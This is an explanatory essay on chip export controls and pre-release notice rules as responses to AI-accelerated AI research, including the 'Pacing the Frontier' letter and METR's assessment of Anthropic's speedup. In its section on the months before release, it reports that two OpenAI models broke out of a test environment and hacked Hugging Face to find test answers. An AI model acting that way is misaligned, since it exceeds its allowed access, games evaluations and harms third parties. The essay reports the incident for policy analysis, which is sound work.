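# Chip export controls and pre-release notice rules as responses to AI that speeds up AI research

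## What are these two kinds of rule, and why does faster AI research bring them together?

Chip export controls forbid companies to sell the most powerful AI chips to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. Pre-release notice rules require AI developers to tell a public authority about a powerful model before releasing it. Governments introduced chip controls as a national security measure aimed at rival states, and notice rules to give officials some warning of what developers are about to release. During 2026, a further argument for both gained support. AI models now do a large share of the work of building newer models, and some of the people who run that work doubt that anyone could keep control of it if it went much faster.

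### Compute, and why governments reach for chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms, and computing power, or "compute". During training, a neural network processes large amounts of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Running the model afterwards means using the finished weights to answer a question or write a program.

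Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, typically takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Running one copy takes far fewer, but the copies serving all users can together use many times as much compute as training did. Research also uses compute, because researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it.

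Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, and border inspections won't find the copies. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to control. Data centres that use many chips are large and draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer. Officials can count chips and rate their performance. And very few firms make them. As of early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia, the American designer, had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government that can instruct those few firms has leverage over the whole supply, and new entrants would need years to weaken it.

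Chip controls are less effective once a model is trained, because the model is a file that thieves can steal or its owner can publish. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so the same number of chips can train a more capable model each year. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, list both problems among the limits of that approach.

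### How an export control works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls that matter most here. According to its guidance to exporters (BIS, 2020), whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter is responsible for working this out. For a chip, the company finds the classification number on the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics, and compares it with a chart of countries. It then checks the buyer against lists of restricted parties, and the intended use against a set of prohibited or restricted uses. If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the company must apply to BIS and wait. The same chip may therefore need a licence for one country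 but not another, and even an unlisted item needs one for some destinations, buyers and uses.

The law also covers software and technology, so the Commerce Department can apply it to an AI model. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the department used the law to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

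### Notice, review and approval

Rules about releasing a model have three levels of strictness. In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes training a model called Heron in March and plans to sell access to it from July.

Under a thirty-day *notice* rule, the developer sends the authority a filing in June that describes Heron and the safety tests the company ran on it. Officials can read the filing, ask questions and warn other agencies, but they cannot stop the July release.

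*Review* gives government testers access to Heron itself, and they might spend June trying to make it carry out a cyberattack. They may learn things the company did not know or did not volunteer. Some reviews are voluntary and others are compulsory, but a bad result does not by itself block the release.

An *approval* rule keeps Heron off the market until the authority agrees. Unless the law sets a deadline for the answer, the authority can block Heron just by not answering.

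In practice, governments blur these steps. Officials who have no formal power to approve a release may still be able to pressure a company in other ways, and a company that depends on their goodwill may treat their advice as an order. The Fortune report *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes one such case. US officials concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities like those that had prompted action against Anthropic, and OpenAI then had to postpone the general launch and offer the model in tiers with limited access.

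### The months before release

The authority receives Heron's filing in June, but the developer's staff have had Heron since March. When a company uses its own model without releasing it, for research among other things, this is called internal deployment. By June, copies of Heron may have spent three months writing code and running experiments for the model that will replace it.

The gap matters more for automated research than for most other risks of AI. A company can use a new model to help build its next one before the public release, while a stranger who wants help with a cyberattack usually has to wait for it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, argues that the systems that matter are used inside the companies first, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. The paper's co-authors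 include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so this account comes partly from people inside the companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) concludes that legal requirements that begin at public deployment do not address these risks at all.

A model can also do damage before release. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that internal deployment might be more dangerous than external deployment if security was poor, since a model inside the company is closer to private code and to its own weights. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that, according to OpenAI, one of the two was a research prototype that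 the company never intended to release. A notice rule triggered by release would therefore not have required OpenAI to file anything about that model.

How strong a rule is and when it applies are separate choices. If the authority refused to approve Heron's release, the developer could lose a lot of revenue but still use Heron to develop its successor. For anyone worried about automated research, a notice due in March may therefore be more useful than the power to block Heron's release in July.

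### Automated research and the loop

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the research and engineering on new AI models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, counts any use of AI to accelerate this work as automation, and uses "fully automated" only when AI systems run the entire process. The work includes engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment and keeping a training run going, and judgement about which experiments are worth the compute, which researchers often call "taste".

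Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Chan and colleagues break it into two steps, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and that workforce produces better AI systems. If the loop ran strongly enough, it could compress years of progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. It could also stall because compute runs short or good ideas get harder to find.

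People use the term loosely, which causes some needless disagreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves it for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says AI has not reached that point. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for something already starting across the industry. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to the full loop and the second to a partial one in which people still choose the goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing weak loops as arguably already running and fully autonomous ones as still hypothetical.

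The speed of the loop matters for both kinds of rule. Better chips take years to reach a data centre because somebody has to build factories and machines, but Chan and colleagues observe that better software can go back into the research process almost at once. An authority that hears about models only at each public release would miss the important steps that happen between releases.

### What each kind of rule can change

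When the United States uses export controls to withhold advanced chips from China, Chinese developers have less compute than they otherwise would, so the American lead in AI should grow, or at least shrink more slowly. IFP credits the controls with an American lead of roughly eight months in model capabilities. The controls do not slow American companies and may even help them, because chips are scarce and, as IFP points out, each one sold to China is one that American organisations cannot use.

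A notice rule gives a government information but does not change the developer's schedule. The information is useful because officials can hardly limit something they cannot see. Chan and colleagues treat visibility into automated research and the power to constrain it as separate tasks for policymakers, and put visibility first. They want much more than the usual description of a finished product, including the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems, the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, and the way companies divide compute between experiments and the AI systems that do the research.

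Neither rule sets the pace of AI progress in the country that adopts it. To do that, a government would need another rule, such as a cap on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or a waiting period before a company may use a new model to build a stronger one. It could also use controls on chips, and Sastry and colleagues include changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy. But those controls would have to apply to domestic data centres, which export controls are designed not to restrict.

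People nonetheless discuss the two together because of competition. A company or country that slows down alone expects to lose ground to its rivals. Supporters of tighter chip controls answer that a longer lead would let the leading country be more cautious. Supporters of notice rules answer that no one can agree to a limit, or recognize when one is needed, without knowing what is happening inside the companies. If both are right, export controls give the leading country time to slow down, and notice rules help its government judge when to do so. Both claims are open to dispute, and a government could accept either one without the other.

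### "Pacing the Frontier"

An open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, brought the debates together. Its signers, who all worked at companies that build frontier models, wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to gain time. They added that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. The signers wanted the means to do this later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

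They also named no specific rule. The text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, contains nothing about chips, export licences, notice periods or approval. The closest phrase is about building on work already under way to monitor the release of frontier models.

Counts of the signers differ because the list kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 a day later, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. An early tally that Mowshowitz quotes, using LinkedIn staff numbers, put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's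 employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signers were a small minority of the workforce but included many of its most senior scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

The timing helped, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only a week before, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

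The signers agreed on the request but disagreed a good deal about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would stay limited in scope. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signer, wanted to begin with more openness at home about training and internal deployment, which comes close to a notice rule with an early trigger. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,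 a research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the wording was too soft for the danger.

Others soon began to propose details that the signers had left out. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up an agreed framework for pacing. In an essay that month, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then attempting a global arrangement. IFP found the letter's idea of pacing vague enough to cover almost any policy and offered 23 recommendations of its own. These include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a law requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, including risks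 from models they use only in-house.

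## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The case for pacing starts from the claim that AI already speeds up AI research. People who say this often treat three claims as one: that AI does a large share of the work, that the work goes faster, and that models improve faster as a result. By December 2026, the evidence for the first was strong. The evidence for the second comes mostly from people estimating their own speed, and the evidence for the third comes mostly from inside one company.

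Claims about how much AI speeds up research can differ widely even when they describe the same project. In a hypothetical ten-week project, a team spends four weeks writing code and six weeks running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. If AI does all the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so the team is only about 1.6 times as fast. Its models may not improve 1.6 times as fast either, because the team may already have tried its best ideas.

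### AI's share of the work

Anthropic has published the most figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's share around the time of the company's June essay, and Anthropic put the share at over 90% of code contributions in September in a securities filing the following month. Anthropic wrote in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures quantity over quality. In the October filing, it reported more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. The two figures may count code in slightly different ways, but nobody at Anthropic suggests that research became five times as productive between the two quarters.

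AI research takes judgement as well as coding. To test judgement, Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. IFP reports that in another experiment, on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. The result is striking, but progress on this problem could be scored, and much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing problems before anyone knows how to score them.

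Anthropic's broadest estimate is that Claude, supervised by humans, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, and they could have overrated their own contribution or mistaken a long stretch of routine work for leadership. The rise is so large that some of it is probably real, but the 26% figure is much less reliable than a count of code contributions.

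METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has since studied Anthropic from the outside. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The employees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through contributions it makes on its own. METR saw signs that AI's own contributions would soon matter more.

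### The speed of the work

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls very little weight. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, people answered with little effort, and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

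Estimates of the speedup are smaller when surveys ask more careful questions. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who finishes three times as many tasks may be adding tasks that were not worth doing before. Respondents also thought the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR has reservations about answers like these and about how companies use them. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as negative, and it recommended a larger sample and finer answer options.

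An experiment would be more convincing than a survey, and METR has tried to run one in which software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. By February 2026, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who refuse are probably the ones who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Anyone who repeats the test with better tools will face the same difficulty.

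### The pace of improvement in the models

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI model the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

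METR calculated in January 2026 that, in the current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon has doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023, which is why some writers give a doubling time of seven months and others four. The faster trend began well before Claude led a noticeable share of anyone's research, so automation is unlikely to be its main cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar acceleration on several measures and linked it to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem step by step before they answer.

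The time horizon can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026, because the models have become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added that warning in May, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and had added no newer model by August.

Benchmark indexes, which combine scores from many tests into one number, have a higher ceiling. Their results conflicted in 2026. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trendline, while Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August, according to IFP.

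In its November assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

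METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and at 2 times with it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since, which fits Amodei's statement that AI-driven progress has been drastically faster "since roughly this summer".

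There are several reasons to doubt METR's estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Once he allows for that, the remaining trend is about 1.4 times the old one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* calls this the strongest objection it has seen. METR notes that the rate before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. It also notes that the index covers work that is easy to check; messier work may have gained less.

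The replies to Ord are harder to judge. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for its conclusion and left only the test scores. METR says the private evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Some informed sceptics have changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who also researches AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies, hoping to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced.

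Epoch's finding and METR's can both be right. Epoch measured the whole field in August, while METR measured one company in October, with access to that company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. A speed-up at Anthropic on easily graded tasks therefore looks well supported, though its size is uncertain. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging the 80% that METR attributes to AI.

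### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

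A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement, in the looser sense of the term, had sped up Google's development and improved its models.

The situation may have changed within the month, since Google released another model, Neon, in November. The statements also conflict less than they seem to. AI can contribute a great deal to research without raising its overall pace, for instance if the easy gains have run out and a team needs the extra help to keep progressing at the same rate. But Kavukcuoglu was describing a recovery against OpenAI and Anthropic, and the article gives no measurement to support the claim. The October report had an index and a breakdown of code changes, so it deserves more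 weight on whether Google had sped up by October.

### Why experts disagree about what comes next

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, covers an expert workshop on automated research. The participants disagreed about where automation would lead, and CSET attributed much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works. New evidence might not settle the dispute, because people with opposite expectations could each interpret the same early data as consistent with their own view.

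One group expects a shortage of some input, usually compute, to limit progress no matter how much code AI writes. Benjamin Todd judged earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. IFP adds that gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to other work, and that even full automation might only sustain the current trend. The other group expects AI research to keep accelerating. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found none likely to stop further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

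The forecasts vary widely too. A simple METR model cited by IFP projects that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by 2028. Todd, whose view has shifted since his earlier essay, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead most research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. These dates mostly come from extrapolating short trends, and the 26% figure behind Todd's dates covers only a few months.

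If AI did a growing share of the research at several companies but their models kept improving at the same rate, that would be good evidence of a bottleneck. Faster and faster gains in algorithmic efficiency, without matching growth in staff or in compute for experiments, would be hard to explain without the feedback loop. Scores on messy, open-ended work would also help distinguish the two views, since both sides already expect fast gains on tasks with a checkable answer.

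### What a regulator could observe today

An official with no special powers can follow the scores of released models, but these arrive late because companies finish training models before releasing them. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased when METR reported on them. Officials can also study public research contests. METR has done this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, by sorting the contributions into those from humans and those from AI agents. Anyone can repeat this analysis, but a small public model is a poor proxy for a frontier company's secret methods.

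Company disclosures contain more information, but they depend on how the company interprets its own data. Anthropic set its own early-warning threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, it said that research was much faster with AI but had not yet doubled in speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, which anyone relying on the August report would have learned about three months late.

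The most useful data are inside the companies. Mowshowitz lists what METR could examine, including the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by type of work, spending on AI agents, staff numbers, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR wrote about a hundred pages based on this material, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker one when a regulator can protect secrets. METR's assessment also covers only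 Anthropic. For Google, an official has the October report and the November interview, but no comparable outside assessment.

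## Would a shortage of chips slow automated AI research?

Export controls can affect automated AI research only if a lack of chips holds that research back. METR found that no bottleneck was likely to stop Anthropic within a year, but Anthropic keeps getting more chips. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows fourfold each year. METR's finding therefore doesn't show how a shortage would affect research in a country under export controls. The effect would depend on how far extra AI labour can replace chips, which nobody has measured well.

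### What research uses chips for

AI research uses chips for experiments, for the final training run that produces the model a company releases, and for running any AI systems that do the research.

The final training run accounts for a small part of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6% over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars. They also measure money, which overstates experiments' share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

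Leading companies also use more compute for development than for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, serving customers may have taken as much as 44%. The best available figures for OpenAI are older. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 it spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1 billion for research, against $1.8 billion for running models for users. Epoch AI also found that at Z.ai, which has few customers, research and development took about twenty times as much compute as serving did in the first half of 2025.

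The fastest-growing use of chips is running the AI researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. In July, OpenAI had said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share itself, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says it was probably still low.

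Anthropic and OpenAI both describe compute as scarce. Anthropic's filing refers to a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than the company can supply. OpenAI calls compute one of the limits on its research and expects it to matter more as other limits are removed. In August, OpenAI's researchers were running a record number of experiments per person, but the company had also acquired many more chips, so it is unclear how much AI agents contributed to the record.

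A company that loses some chips can reassign others. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to those models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used the chips elsewhere, and growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the fall. A company short of chips could similarly move some from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which supported $16.29 billion of revenue, and that revenue helps pay for the next chips. A mild shortage might therefore hurt a company's customers before it hurt its research.

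### How far labour can replace chips

Economists usually treat this question with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The parameter a is the weight on compute, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. People normally quote the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r), instead of r. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use s% more compute per unit of labour.

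When s is below 1, the scarcer input caps output, however plentiful the other becomes. When s is above 1, there is no cap, because enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), which also has no cap but gives smaller and smaller gains.

Suppose that a is 0.5 and that compute, labour and output all start at 1. Automation then multiplies labour by ten while compute stays the same. If s is 0.5, r is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If the country then loses half its experimental compute, output falls to 1/(1 + 0.05), or 0.95, a loss of about 48%. The same steps for other values of s give these results:

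| s | Output after labour rises tenfold | Loss from halving compute before automation | Loss from halving compute after automation | Labour needed to make up the later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 33% | 48% | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 29% | 29% | 20 times the original |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 27% | 14% | 12 times the original |

For a government considering chip controls, the value of s hardly matters before automation but matters a great deal afterward. Before automation, halving a rival's compute cuts its research output by roughly 30% whatever the value of s. After automation, if s is 0.5, a country that has lost half its compute can add researchers without limit and never exceed the output it had before the loss.

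The example leaves out that AI researchers also run on chips. If AI does nearly all the research and a country loses half of *all* its chips, both K and L are halved, and the formula gives half the output whatever s is. So losing chips slows an automated research programme even if labour is an excellent substitute for experiments. The value of s determines whether better software can later make up for the loss by getting more AI labour out of the remaining chips.

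### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first serious attempt to estimate s for AI research. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and labour can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and measured how closely compute per employee followed the relative price.

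Their baseline estimate of s is 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute. Their second version assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative s, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

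Neither estimate is reliable. The baseline falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. Their staff counts include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Above all, they had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, because the method relies on changes. But assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu accept that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

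Choosing between the two versions depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations had needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, which is within reach of a university laboratory. But developers report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. A country with few chips could therefore produce many ideas but have trouble finding out which ones work.

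More recent work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 results as inconclusive. They would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Companies could survey their managers in an afternoon, though the answers would be opinions.

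### Could better software be enough?

The argument about s is part of a larger debate over whether AI research could accelerate without new chips. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that it could happen if AI takes over AI research, because the feedback from better AI to faster research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

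Whitfill and Wu model the conditions under which a shortage of chips would slow automated AI research. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate θ × A^φ × Y^λ, where Y is research input, θ is a constant, φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one, and λ describes how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the amount of research labor, L, rises with A.

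If s is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1, which is possible according to earlier studies of research productivity. If s is below 1, the shortage of compute caps Y, and runaway progress requires φ alone to be greater than 1. Each discovery would then have to make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could produce runaway progress without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and the history of most technologies suggests the same.

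Epoch AI objected early on that s is probably below 1. Lacking data on AI research, it cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what this would imply. With a at 0.5, unlimited numbers of AI researchers could make software progress at most about six times as fast as it is now. Estimates from the wider economy put the maximum between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

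Forethought thinks the lower figures are implausible. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early, whereas a washing machine factory can't learn how its large machines will turn out by building small ones. The manufacturing figures also come from adding more workers, while AI researchers may become cleverer and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Economists also measured s while the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so applying their numbers to a millionfold increase in labour means extrapolating far beyond their data.

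Forethought also answers the version of the argument in which progress depends on frontier-sized experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible experiments at that size fell. Progress did not slow, as it should have if it depended on those experiments.

This is a good argument, but work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, finds that better algorithms have mostly helped large models and have done much less for small ones. Progress may have kept up because training runs kept growing, and it might fade in a country that could no longer enlarge them. However, companies that expected to have more chips every year had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale, and a company without that prospect might look for different methods and find them.

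Forethought guesses that s lies between about 0.83 and 1, which would make compute a serious constraint only after software had improved enormously. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could match the effect of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. It published this as a rough note, and the range is based on judgement rather than measurement.

Epoch AI's position has changed. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the returns to AI research by a factor of about three, to below the level needed for acceleration. They assumed that s is 1 and that compute has two thirds of the weight, so only a third of any growth in labour feeds through to research. By July 2026, Epoch AI was describing very rapid improvement after full automation as "actually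 quite plausible", or at least not clearly ruled out by the known bottlenecks.

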